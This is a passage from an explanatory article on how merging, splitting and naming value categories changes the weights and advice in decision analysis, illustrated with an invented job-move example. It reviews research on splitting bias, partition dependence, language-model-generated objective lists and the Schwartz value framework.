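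If a person kept answering "why", every heading would eventually become "a good life", which wouldn't help them choose between two cities. Keeney stops when the answer is a fundamental reason for caring about the problem at hand, so the stopping point depends on the decision. A low monthly repayment might be fundamental for someone choosing between two loans, but only a means for someone deciding whether to move away from their mother.

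### How a means can count one value twice

In the invented example, staying beats taking the job by 70 points to 30. The person rated "my trade" at 100, "not owing anyone" at 75 and each of the other three headings at 25. Suppose the assistant adds a row for "higher salary". The person wants the money only to clear the debt, so they rate it at 75 too. The ratings now add up to 325:

$$\text{take the job: } \frac{75 + 75}{325} \approx 0.46 \qquad \text{stay: } \frac{100 + 25 + 25 + 25}{325} \approx 0.54$$

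If the assistant then adds "more savings", which the person rates at 75 and also wants only because of the debt, the job wins by 56 points to 44. The table now counts the debt three times, although it bothers the person no more than before.

Some means are worth keeping because they serve more than one end. Keeney's example is an agency that wants to protect bears and measures both the size of the bear population and the area of good habitat. If habitat matters only because bears need it, measuring both counts the bears twice. But if birds, smaller animals and plants live there too, the agency can keep both measures, as long as the weight for habitat leaves out its value to the bears. The salary might pay for the children's music lessons as well as the debt. A row for "money for the kids" would then be fair, if its weight reflected only the value of the lessons.

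A means removed from the table is still worth discussing, because it can suggest new options. Once the person says the salary is for paying off the debt, the assistant can ask how else they might pay it off. They could perhaps agree a repayment plan with the brother who lent the money, and stay where they are.

### What makes a good set of objectives

Keeney's book lists nine properties that a set of objectives should have. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, used these properties to rate lists of objectives that a language model had written for six published decision problems. The ratings ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the list has the property) to 7 (strongly agree).

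| Property | What it requires | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Everyone involved can follow it, with as little jargon as possible | 6.25 |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | 5 |
| Measurable | Each objective has a clear measure | 5 |
| Operational | People can get the information they need to score the options | 5 |
| Essential | The list includes only what people must consider to find the best option | 3 |
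| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | 3 |
| Complete | Nothing that might reasonably affect the choice is missing | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | People can judge each objective separately and then combine the results | 2.75 |
| Concise | The list groups very similar objectives together | 2 |

Merging categories can make a set more concise and less redundant, but the merged set should be checked for completeness in case something was dropped. The additive model also depends on decomposability, which means that the value of one thing doesn't depend on another. When it does, adding their scores gives the wrong answer, and merging them can correct it.

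Suppose the person had listed "Sundays off" and "living near the old street" as two categories, each with a weight of 0.05, and wanted both only so that they could get to the Sunday table. A job four hours away with free Sundays would earn 5 of the 10 available points, and so would a nearby job that required Sunday shifts, though neither would let them attend the lunch. "Getting to the Sunday table" works better as one category, in which both jobs score zero.

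### How well models build a set

The six problems came from articles in the journal *Decision Analysis* and included evacuating large buildings, planning cybersecurity and developing automated driving systems. Experienced analysts had already worked out objectives for each one, so Simon and Siebert could see what the lists from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini left out. They gave the model two prompts for each problem. The simple one asked only for a set of objectives. The detailed one also defined all nine properties and told the model to leave out means objectives. At least one author of each original article reviewed the ratings.

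Eleven of the twelve lists contained 20 objectives. Most were sensible individually, so the lists scored well on being understandable and measurable, but many of the objectives overlapped. For automated driving, the model listed minimising response time, which matters because of its effect on safety, but neither of its two lists covered speed or comfort. Keeney thought the two lists for evacuating buildings were better than most individuals could create, but not fit for a quality decision analysis.

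The detailed prompt helped little. It raised only 15 of the 54 ratings, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six. The model mostly failed to follow the instruction about means objectives. Telling an assistant "don't repeat yourself" may therefore do little to stop it from counting one value twice.

Two further techniques worked better together than alone. On two of the six problems, Simon and Siebert added advice on how to think of objectives, such as making a wish list, and then criticised the model's first attempt without telling it how to improve. With both techniques, each list shrank to six objectives. Ratings rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5 for nonredundancy, and from 2 to 4.5 and 5 for conciseness. Simon and Siebert warn that a layperson couldn't easily write such a critique. But people can point out some overlaps in their own lists without training, for example by saying "the salary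 is only for the debt".

Whether a model merges too much or too little seems to depend on the task. Models often form broader themes than people do when they sort interviews, but nobody had asked the model to sort anything when it produced the long lists. An assistant that produces 20 overlapping objectives in one conversation might therefore reduce a person's list to "Family, Career, Financial security" in another.

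These ratings are hard to apply to current assistants helping individuals. They covered only GPT-4o Mini, a small model that is now well out of date. Simon and Siebert tried Claude, Gemini and Grok on only some of the prompts, as a check, and found broadly the same pattern, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. Press releases from INFORMS (2025), which publishes the journal, and from Siebert's institution, MCI (2026), could give the impression that the ratings covered several models. Simon and Siebert didn't rate the experts' lists, so the scores can't show how large the gap was. All six problems concerned organisations or public policy. The researchers avoided personal decisions because people's preferences differ too much for anyone to write a credible reference list.

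### Dividing the work between the person and the model

Since the model was good at single objectives and poor at whole sets, Simon and Siebert recommend dividing the work in four steps:

1. People write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't anchor them, and then the model writes another.
2. People combine the two lists by hand. They keep an item that appears on only one list if it is essential and doesn't repeat another.
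3. The model improves the wording of individual objectives, and people then merge or remove objectives until the set is concise and decomposable.
4. People check that the whole set fits the decision.

They think these steps would also help with smaller, individual decisions, even without an analyst. That seems plausible for the first two, which resemble the advice to list objectives unaided before looking at anyone else's. The third is harder, because it means recognising when one objective is only a means to another.

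Simon and Siebert demonstrated the steps on energy decisions in a department of defence, using an invented list of human objectives. The nine objectives on that list and twelve from the model became nine after the second step and six after the third. Simon and Siebert combined keeping operations going during energy disruptions with protecting energy systems from attack, and called the result "Minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics". They removed operational readiness because it was a means to mission capability.

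One objective disappeared through two edits that each had a reason. The human list included minimising energy consumption. The model reworded this as minimising energy use without reducing mission capability. Simon and Siebert then changed it to "Maximize mission capability", because they thought other objectives captured the effects of energy use. The list no longer included using less energy for its own sake. The same could happen to "my trade" if an assistant expanded it to "progress in my trade" and then shortened it to "progress".

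The four steps are a recommendation, and the study did not test them against another procedure. In a later study closer to personal decisions, *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) posed as an ordinary buyer looking for an electric car for up to €35,000 in Slovenia. They asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 each to list criteria and arrange them in a hierarchy. They judged both hierarchies comparable to the work of the best university students, and thought that getting such a list in a minute could save days or even weeks.

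ChatGPT's hierarchy still has the kinds of faults that Simon and Siebert found. It includes energy used per 100 km under range and the cost of electricity per 100 km under running costs, so an efficient car gets credit twice. That may be fair if the buyer cares about both range and money, but the hierarchy also scores range directly. At the top level, the heading "Responsibility" covers both crash safety and recycled materials. A parent who cares a lot about crash safety and very little about recycled materials would have trouble weighting that heading.

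Bohanec and colleagues point out that the models supply generalised preferences from their training data, so users have to check them and ask for changes. Their evidence is one imaginary purchase, which they judged themselves. *CritLens*, the tool for decisions based on reviews, tries to prevent overlap by having the model explain step by step why its criteria are distinct. The explanation may help the user notice an overlap, but it can't show that the grouping is right. In both cases the model wrote the criteria itself. Merging a list that somebody has written about their own life is a different task, because only that person knows what the headings mean.

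### When a merge reverses a decision

Earlier, an assistant suggested that "my trade" and "not owing anyone" were both about independence, and the person was delighted with the word. Suppose they adopt it as a single category and then hear about two more jobs, P and Q, that differ only in these two respects. Job P is mostly paperwork but would nearly clear the debt. Job Q would keep them in their trade for a modest pay rise. The table scores both jobs on the same 0-to-1 scales as before, so the original weights still apply.

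| Value category | Weight | Job P | Job Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| my trade | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| not owing anyone | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Total, kept apart** | | **0.31** | **0.33** |
| Independence (simple average) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **Total, merged** | | **0.35** | **0.315** |

Job Q ranks first if the categories stay separate, but job P ranks first if the assistant merges them. The merged category has the correct total weight, 0.70, but a simple average gives its two parts equal weight even though the person cares more about the trade.

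To see when merging is safe, call the two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and an option's scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. The merged category keeps every total exactly the same if its score is the weighted average of the two:

$$s_{\text{merged}} = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2}{w_1 + w_2}$$

This gives about 0.44 for job P and 0.47 for job Q, so Q wins again. A simple average changes an option's total by:

$$\frac{(w_2 - w_1)(s_1 - s_2)}{2}$$

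For job P this is +0.04, and for job Q it is −0.015. Together they move the comparison by 0.055, more than Q's lead of 0.02. The change is zero if the two weights are equal. If the gap between the two scores, $s_1 - s_2$, is the same for every option, all the totals move by the same amount and the comparison is unaffected. Merging Mum, the kids and the Sunday table was safe in the original decision for both reasons, since they had equal weights and each option affected all three alike.

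An assistant or a person may score "independence" by overall impression instead of averaging its parts. Nobody then knows how much the trade counted compared with the debt, and their relative weight may differ from one job to the next. Even with a correct weighted average, if the brother later forgave the debt, a score of 0.44 wouldn't show how much of job P's appeal had gone. The assistant can avoid both problems by using "independence" as a heading and keeping a separate row for each part under it.

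### Different ways to merge two identities

People also ask assistants to help describe who they are, in a profile or an application, where "merge" can mean several things. In *Social Identity Complexity*, Roccas and Brewer (2002) studied how people see the relationship between the groups they belong to. Someone who thinks their groups overlap almost completely has a simple identity, with a single "us", while someone who accepts that the groups differ has a more complex identity that includes more people.

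Roccas and Brewer distinguish four ways of holding two group identities together. Take a woman in Leeds who is both a nurse and Polish:

- **Intersection:** "us" means people who are both, so she identifies with other Polish nurses.
- **Dominance:** one group comes first. She is a nurse, and being Polish only describes what kind of nurse she is.
- **Compartmentalisation:** the setting decides. She is a nurse on the ward and Polish at home.
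- **Merger:** "us" includes anyone who belongs to either group.

If a woman tells an assistant "I'm a nurse and I'm Polish" and it writes "Polish nurse" in her profile, it has chosen the intersection, the smallest of these groups. That may be wrong if she feels she belongs with all nurses and all Poles. In Roccas and Brewer's initial studies, stress affected how complex people's identities were, so she might also describe herself differently during a crisis than in a calm month.

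The theory concerns groups rather than values, but a person can combine two values in similar ways, and which way they choose can change a decision. If "independence" requires both the trade and freedom from debt, a job's score for independence is the lower of its scores on those two values, but if either is enough, it is the higher.

| How the person combines the two values | Job P | Job Q | Better job |
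|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (lower score) | 0.1 | 0.3 | Q |
| The trade comes first | 0.1 | 0.6 | Q |
| The debt comes first | 0.9 | 0.3 | P |
| Either is enough (higher score) | 0.9 | 0.6 | P |

Compartmentalisation has no row because it doesn't produce a single score. The person might think about the trade when choosing work and about the debt when planning a budget, and never want to combine them. An assistant can find out which description fits by asking about a case where the person has one but not the other, such as "Would you feel independent if you owed nothing but spent all day at a desk?"

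### Deciding that two people hold the same value

Researchers who study many people's values have to decide when two people hold the same value, and some use software to do this. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted a shared set of values for training language models. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans, and a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed each person about how ChatGPT should respond to one of three difficult questions, including one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework.

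The chatbot turned each interview into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when making the kind of choice they discussed. The list leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but only the intimacy they hope for belongs on the card. These lists can separate values that share a name. "Honesty", for example, can become one card about admitting the limits of the evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

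To remove duplicates, Klingefjord and colleagues built up a pool of standard cards, which started empty. After each interview, the software wrote a new card. Before showing the participant anything, it searched the pool for cards with similar lists, ignoring the titles. A language model then judged whether any of them expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the standard card and rated how well it represented what they cared about. If none did, the new card joined the pool.

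The model could treat two cards as the same only if all of these were true:

- Someone following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
- A person who had written one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
- Both cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- Both people would see any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct it on both cards.

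The process ended with 85 values, and 95% of participants felt that their deduplicated value represented them well. That is encouraging, but participants with a match rated the standard card without first seeing the one from their own interview, so they couldn't easily tell what it had left out. The order of the interviews also mattered, because everyone who matched an existing value received the wording of the first person to express it.

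Other projects use looser rules. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, grouped 2,288 values by similarity, had GPT-4o name the groups, and merged those with identical or very similar names. Merging by name could combine two kinds of honesty that the cards would keep apart. The groupings matched human judgements in 96.7% of the cases where two annotators agreed, but this figure excludes the cases that people found hardest to settle.

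*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives guidelines for judging whether one set of scoring criteria already covers a criterion from another. Unlike the values-card rules, these guidelines don't count two criteria as distinct just because one is more detailed. A general criterion can cover a specific one if the same event, or a very similar one, would affect the scores for both. This test is good for finding double counting in a personal list. If missing Mum's hospital appointment would lower the scores for both "looking after Mum" and "being there for appointments", the two overlap. But an assistant that used the same test to choose headings could replace every specific heading with a general one, so the stricter values-card rules are safer for choosing headings.

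Klingefjord and colleagues also found a way to relate values without merging them. They showed participants short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and asked whether that person had become wiser. On motivating a child, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity made the person wiser, because both values aimed at something like a sense of achievement and curiosity did it better. They saw no such relationship between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, two values that were important in different ways. The project kept a separate card for each of the three values and recorded the link between the first two.

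An assistant could do something similar with "my trade" and "career". If the person says they used to want promotions but now care more about doing the work well, the assistant can keep both headings and note which one came later and why.

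## Splitting a category and what it does to its weight

An assistant should split a value category when the options affect its parts differently or when the heading hides a conflict. The job with weekdays away, for example, affected Mum and the Sunday table differently, though both came under "Family". Even a heading the person wrote can hide a conflict. "Looking after Mum" could include both being nearby and being able to pay for a carer, and a better-paid job in another city would make it harder to be nearby and easier to pay. With a single row for Mum, both options might get a middling score, and the person could conclude that moving would hardly affect her. With two rows, the person would see that moving would affect her a great deal, for better and for worse, and might think of a new option, such as staying put and getting a smaller pay rise to cover a carer two mornings a week.

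In the additive model, splitting a category shouldn't change how much it counts. If "looking after Mum" has a weight of 0.10, "being nearby" and "paying for care" should share that 0.10, perhaps as 0.06 and 0.04. But if the person weighs the new list from scratch, splitting bias may push the total for the two parts above 0.10. An assistant can therefore make something count for more just by describing it in more detail. A thorough model could easily write four rows about work (salary, promotion, training and contacts) and one about family.

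### The evidence for splitting bias

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested this with *value trees*, diagrams in which broad objectives branch into more specific attributes. Every tree had three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree that had more detail.

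The bias appeared with several ways of asking for weights. It was somewhat smaller when researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options than when people weighed each attribute separately. Weber and colleagues think more detail makes an attribute more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) suggest instead that people begin by giving every attribute in a group the same weight, then adjust towards what they think but stop too soon. A value listed as three headings starts with three shares, and too little adjustment leaves it with more weight than it would have had as one heading.

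To test this, Jacobi and Hobbs asked employees of an electric utility to weigh the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Each employee did so twice, once with all the attributes in one list and once group by group through a tree. The weights fitted the explanation. They then used their model to estimate what each person's weights would have been without the bias, and examined how the corrected weights changed the ranking of the plans.

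For a single list of headings, a simple version of the idea is:

$$\text{stated weight} = (1-a)\,\frac{1}{n} + a\,w$$

Here $n$ is the number of headings, $w$ is the weight the person would give a heading after long thought, and $a$ is how far they move from equal weights towards $w$. If $a$ is 1 there is no bias, and if $a$ is 0 every heading gets the same weight.

### How a merge can reverse the advice

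Suppose the person in the invented example gets a different offer from the other city. This job would keep them in their trade, on better projects than they get at home, and the pay would clear most of what they owe. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving scores 0.2 for family, 0.9 for the trade and 0.8 for not owing anyone. Staying scores 0.9 for family, 0.4 for the trade and 0.5 for not owing anyone. The choice would affect Mum, the kids and the Sunday table equally, so each has the same scores as "Family".

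After long thought, the person would give these three concerns weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. In a quick chat, they start from equal weights and move only halfway to those values. If the assistant has merged the family headings, there are three categories and each starts at one-third. If it has kept the person's own five categories, each starts at 0.20, so the three family headings together start at 0.60 and end at 0.45.

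| | After long thought | Three categories | The person's own five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of family, in total | 0.30 | 0.317 | 0.45 |
| Weight of "my trade" | 0.40 | 0.367 | 0.30 |
| Weight of "not owing anyone" | 0.30 | 0.317 | 0.25 |
| **Total for moving** | **0.66** | **0.647** | **0.56** |
| **Total for staying** | **0.58** | **0.590** | **0.65** |

Staying wins with five categories, but moving wins once the assistant merges them into three. The merge alone reversed the advice, since the person, the jobs and the scores are the same in both columns and nothing was renamed. The same merge left the totals unchanged in the original decision because "Family" was given the combined weight of the headings it replaced. Here the person assigns new weights to the merged list, as they would if the assistant asked how much each heading matters.

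The reversal doesn't require the person to adjust exactly halfway from equal weights. Staying wins with five headings whenever they adjust less than about three-quarters of the way, while moving wins with three headings however little they adjust.

The merged list comes closer to this person's considered weights only because family is one of its three headings and also deserves about a third of the weight. Someone else might, after long thought, give family 0.60 and the other two concerns 0.20 each. The list of five would record those weights exactly, while the merged list would reduce family to 0.467. The more accurate list is the one in which family's share of the headings is closer to its share of what the person cares about, and nobody knows that share before asking.

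Weber and colleagues' explanation also makes it hard to say which answer is biased. People forget many of their own objectives until something reminds them. Someone who reads "Family" may think of Mum and the kids but not the Sunday table, and so give the heading too little weight. When they see all three listed, some of the extra weight they give may correct that mistake.

### Correcting the weights afterwards

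Asking the same person to weigh both lists gives enough information to estimate how far they adjusted. In the example, family gets 0.45 as three headings out of five and 0.317 as one out of three. Equal weights would have given it 3/5 and 1/3, so in the simple version of the model:

$$1-a = \frac{0.45 - 0.317}{3/5 - 1/3} = 0.5$$

The person therefore moved halfway. Working backwards from either answer then gives a considered weight of 0.30 for family.

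Real answers are less exact, and rounding alone can change the result. If the person rounded 0.317 up to 0.35, the same calculation would give family 0.36 instead of 0.30. The method also assumes that the person has a considered weight and that it stays the same across both questions. Research on constructed preferences gives good reasons to doubt this for an unfamiliar decision. The person may also change their mind between the two questions because the longer list reminded them of something. An assistant could use the calculation to notice that someone's answers depend on the headings, but it shouldn't present 0.30 as the weight they really give family.

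### What averages hide

Most early evidence for splitting bias came from averages over groups of people. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that an average may not describe anyone in the group. If one person gives family a weight of 0.8 and work 0.2, and another does the reverse, the average for each category is 0.5. This looks like a failure to move from equal weights, although both people have firm and opposite views.

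*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives an example from a later experiment. Participants gave one objective an average weight of about 0.5 when they judged it as a whole and 0.64 when they judged its four parts. One participant was almost perfectly consistent, giving it 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. Some of the others must have been less consistent for the averages to differ this much, but we can't tell from the averages how many people were inconsistent or by how much.

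The experiment did find biases in individuals, though they varied with the person and the structure of the tree. For some people, splitting an attribute lowered its weight. Pöyhönen attributes much of this to people's tendency to choose round, evenly spaced numbers that reflect little more than a ranking. If a method starts by giving the least important item 10 points, someone might rate four items 10, 20, 40 and 70. If it starts by giving the most important item 100, the same person might rate them 70, 80, 90 and 100. Once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the top item gets 0.50 by the first method and 0.29 by the second.

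Splitting a category can raise or lower its weight. Suppose someone ranks "Family" above "the trade" and "the debt", but ranks both of those above "Mum", "the kids" or "the Sunday table" individually. They rate everything in steps of ten.

| | Least important starts at 10 | Most important starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings with three headings | 30, 20, 10 | 100, 90, 80 |
| Weight of family as one heading | 0.50 | 0.37 |
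| Ratings with five headings | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 |
| Weight of family as three headings | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Splitting "Family" lowers its weight if the scale starts at 10 and raises it if the scale starts at 100. An assistant therefore can't apply a standard discount to every split category. It also shouldn't turn a ranking directly into weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show that methods using only the rank order can easily give biased weights after a split. According to Pöyhönen, this happens even if the person's judgements are perfectly consistent.

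### Grouping and the sharing out of money

Assigning weights that add up to 1 means dividing a fixed amount, and grouping also affects how people divide other things. *Partition dependence* is the tendency for people's choices and allocations to change when the same options are grouped differently. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, demonstrated it when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread treats over future periods and chose several items from a menu. They argue that people like to spread their choices around, so anything treated as a separate option attracts a share.

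In one experiment, people divided a donation among one international and four local charity funds. The international fund received 21% on average when all five funds appeared separately, and 55% when the four local funds appeared as parts of a single "local" category.

Fox and colleagues also found that grouping had less influence on people with relevant experience and on people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. If the same is true of personal values, someone who has refused to borrow money for twenty years might give "not owing anyone" the same weight however the list is grouped, while someone considering their first move away from home would be easier to influence.

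The finding about experience has not held up well. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) reports a preregistered replication, planned with Feldman, of three of the original experiments with 607 Americans online. Partition dependence appeared in all three, and in the wine-choice experiment, people with more expertise were just as sensitive to the grouping as everyone else. Where effect sizes could be compared, they were smaller than in the original experiments. The standardised effect fell from 3.54 to 2.12 for dividing financial aid among income groups, and from 1.34 to 0.43 for dividing money among charities.

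That experiment may have been a poor test of expertise. In the published reviews of the replication plan, PCI Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Leonardo Cohen questioned the original measure, which was based on how many bottles of wine people had consumed, because drinking more wine doesn't make someone an expert. He also pointed out that the wines in the original list were more than 15 years out of date. The experiment on firm preferences wasn't among the three that Li repeated, so the replication adds no evidence about that result.

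### When people see that a grouping is arbitrary

An assistant might hope to avoid the problem by telling people that its headings are only one way to divide things. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) tested something similar in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*. They asked people at Wesleyan University, mostly students, how the university should divide its financial aid among applicants from different income groups. Half saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while the rest saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. Both groups read that any bracket could receive 0% or 100%.

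In a second experiment, participants saw both sets of brackets side by side and used the last digit of their student number to find out which to fill in. This gave them strong evidence that the grouping was arbitrary.

| Share of aid for incomes of $75,000 or less | Five brackets below the line | One bracket below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment by Fox and colleagues | 95.9% | 47.7% |
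| Participants saw one set of brackets | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| Participants saw both sets | 93.0% | 51.7% |

Seeing both sets made no reliable difference, and neither did a personal interest in the question. Students who received financial aid were as sensitive to the brackets as those who didn't. Xing and colleagues had expected a weaker effect on this campus, where students had protested about changes to the university's admissions and aid policy. But even among people with strong feelings about financial aid, few would have worked out what share should go to families earning under $75,000.

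Two other tasks produced no effect in adults. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) reports three attempts to repeat an experiment in which people pick sweets from bowls, some holding one kind and some two. How the sweets were divided among the bowls made no difference to what adults chose, even in the attempt that closely matched the original by Fox and colleagues. In *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (2020), Williams, Zax and colleagues asked people to share food tokens fairly among four zoo animals, using two boxes for one animal each and a third box for the other two. Children put extra tokens in the single-animal boxes, younger children more so than older ones. Adults didn't, whether they had twelve tokens or five.

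Both exceptions involve easy judgements. Most people know which sweets they like, and the rule "the same for each animal" works however the animals are grouped. Williams and colleagues offer several explanations for the adults' results, including that the adults had a clearer idea of what the task required. If that is right, people should be most sensitive to headings when they have no rule or settled preference to apply, such as when they have to say how many points out of 100 their trade is worth.

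People's ideals can also depend on how a category is divided. In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, Bogard, West and Fox (2026) asked 165 Americans how wealth ought to be distributed in the United States. When the richest fifth appeared as one group, participants said on average that it should hold 27% of the wealth. When it appeared as three smaller groups, the average combined share was 48%. Few participants would have given the number of groups as a reason for favoring a more unequal society.

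In another experiment, Bogard and colleagues showed people an existing distribution of wealth and asked how fair it was. The grouping influenced their answers when they saw each group's total wealth, but had no clear effect when they saw average wealth per percentile, which adjusts for the size of the group. Personal values can't be adjusted for size as simply, because nobody can count how many concerns "Family" contains.

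### What people infer from a list

In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein (2025) found that the way options were grouped shifted people's choice of a single item by 28 percentage points on average. A preference for spreading things evenly can't explain this, since people can't divide a single item. In one experiment, people chose a charity to receive $10 in their name. When three animal charities appeared on separate lines and three environmental ones shared a line, 85% chose an animal charity. When the animal charities shared a line instead, 53% did.

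When Tannenbaum and colleagues had participants choose between household chores, 82% chose an indoor chore if the indoor chores were listed separately, compared with 44% if they were listed as a group. This counts against one possible explanation for the effect of splitting, which is that people pay more attention to options listed separately. If that were the reason, participants would have dwelt on what makes the chores unpleasant and chosen them less often.

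The evidence favours another explanation, that people treat a list as information about what others choose. Participants assumed that options with their own line were more popular, and they tended to choose what they thought was popular. When they estimated each group's popularity before seeing the list, the effect of grouping fell from 41 points to 29 but didn't disappear, so beliefs about popularity probably aren't the whole cause.

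The same thing could happen with a list of values. If an assistant lists "salary", "promotion" and "training" separately but puts everyone the person loves under "Family", the person may take the list as a sign of what sensible people consider when they change jobs. Estimating popularity first weakened the effect in the experiment, which is another reason to get a rough ranking before showing any headings.

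Another result suggests that grouping matters less to people who have already made up their minds. Participants received $10 and decided how much to give to a stranger, first choosing a range and then an exact amount. When most of the ranges were below $2, 54% gave $2 or more, compared with 73% when most were above $2. Nearly half of participants gave nothing or exactly $5, the two obvious rules for this task. Among everyone else, the gap was wider, at 32% versus 76%. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers identified rule-followers by the amounts they gave, which the ranges could have influenced.

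Researchers wrote the groupings in all these experiments, so the results can't show how strongly an AI assistant's headings would influence people's weights. The influence could be stronger if people think the assistant has understood them and chosen its headings for a reason. It could also be weaker, because users can object to a heading in a chat, which they can't do on a form.

### Asking for weights more carefully

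A person can weigh a grouped list one level at a time, first dividing 100 points among family, trade and debt, then dividing family's points among Mum, the kids and the Sunday table. When the list is long, this is easier than weighing every item at once. But the person never compares the Sunday table directly with their trade, and the total for everything under "Family" depends on how they react to that one word.

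Weighing across the whole list is a better way to start because it lets them make those comparisons. It doesn't remove splitting bias, though, and in the worked example the full list gave family 0.45. The assistant should therefore add up the weights of related headings and check the totals with the person: "Mum, the kids and the Sunday table come to 45 points out of 100, and your trade to 30. Does that sound right?" If the totals surprise the person, they can change the numbers before anyone uses them.

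Questions about concrete trade-offs are useful because people find abstract weights hard to interpret. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people change their weights too little when the range between the worst and best outcomes changes. A concrete question states the range, so the person doesn't have to adjust for it.

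In the worked example, the assistant could ask, "Suppose the debt were paid off either way. Would you still move for the better work?" Staying is 0.7 better for family and moving is 0.5 better for the trade. The weights from three categories give 0.22 for staying and 0.18 for moving, which is close, while the weights from five give 0.32 and 0.15. If the person says they would be torn, the lower weight for family is probably more accurate, and if they say "not a chance", the higher one probably is. Either answer comes from comparing two lives they can imagine, and depends little on how many categories were listed.

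Trade-off questions can introduce their own bias. In an experiment with 336 participants, *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* found that weights shift when every question uses the same attribute for comparison. Using both the most and the least important attributes reduced this bias. An assistant could therefore ask how each concern compares with the trade, then with whatever the person cares about least.

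More generally, Sun (2026) concludes in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* that structured weighting can both create and reduce biases. People's attachment to their current situation influenced the weights they gave, but working through the whole procedure significantly reduced its influence on their final decision, which is encouraging for someone deciding whether to move.

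The person can also weigh two different groupings and compare the results. Xing and colleagues showed that seeing a second grouping isn't enough, but their participants filled in only one set of brackets, so they never had to reconcile two conflicting answers of their own. Pöyhönen recommends having people do this by asking extra questions that check what happens when an attribute is divided, and discussing any inconsistencies with them. In a first test, people who knew more about the method showed less bias, but the groups were small and Pöyhönen calls the results very preliminary.

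If both groupings lead to the same decision, the person can ignore the difference between them. Otherwise, the assistant can work out where the decision changes. In the worked example, if the trade and the debt keep their relative importance, moving wins as long as family's weight is below about 0.37. The person then only has to decide whether family counts for more or less than that. Pöyhönen describes methods that let people give a range instead of a single number and narrow it until one option wins across the whole range. Someone who says that family is "somewhere between 40 and 50 points" can stop there, because staying wins at both ends of that range.

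## Fitting personal values to a standard framework

An assistant can sort what a person says into an existing value framework instead of writing new headings. This can merge, split and rename the person's categories all at once, because the framework sets the number, scope and names of the categories. Researchers have tested these headings on thousands of people, but nobody wrote them with this person's life in mind.

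### Schwartz's nineteen values

Shalom Schwartz defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. His original 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same range of values into nineteen. The table gives shortened versions of that paper's definitions, sorted into the four higher-order groups listed in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*.

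| Group | Value | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop their own ideas and abilities |
| | Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what they do |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power–dominance | Control over people |
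| | Power–resources | Control of material and social resources |
| | Face | A good public image, and no humiliation |
| Conservation | Security–personal | Safety in their immediate surroundings |
| | Security–societal | Safety and stability in society |
| | Tradition | Keeping cultural, family or religious customs |
| | Conformity–rules | Obeying rules, laws and formal obligations |
| | Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming others |
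| | Humility | Recognising how small they are in the scheme of things |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence–caring | The welfare of people close to them |
| | Benevolence–dependability | Being someone their group can rely on |
| | Universalism–concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone |
| | Universalism–nature | Protecting the natural environment |
| | Universalism–tolerance | Accepting people who are different |

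Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation at the expense of conformity. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence.

The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so the boundaries between values are partly a matter of choice. In 1992 Schwartz called his own division of it "arbitrary". The 2012 paper accepts dividing it into nineteen, ten, four or even two values, depending on what a researcher wants to study. It also places hedonism, face and humility on the borders between groups.

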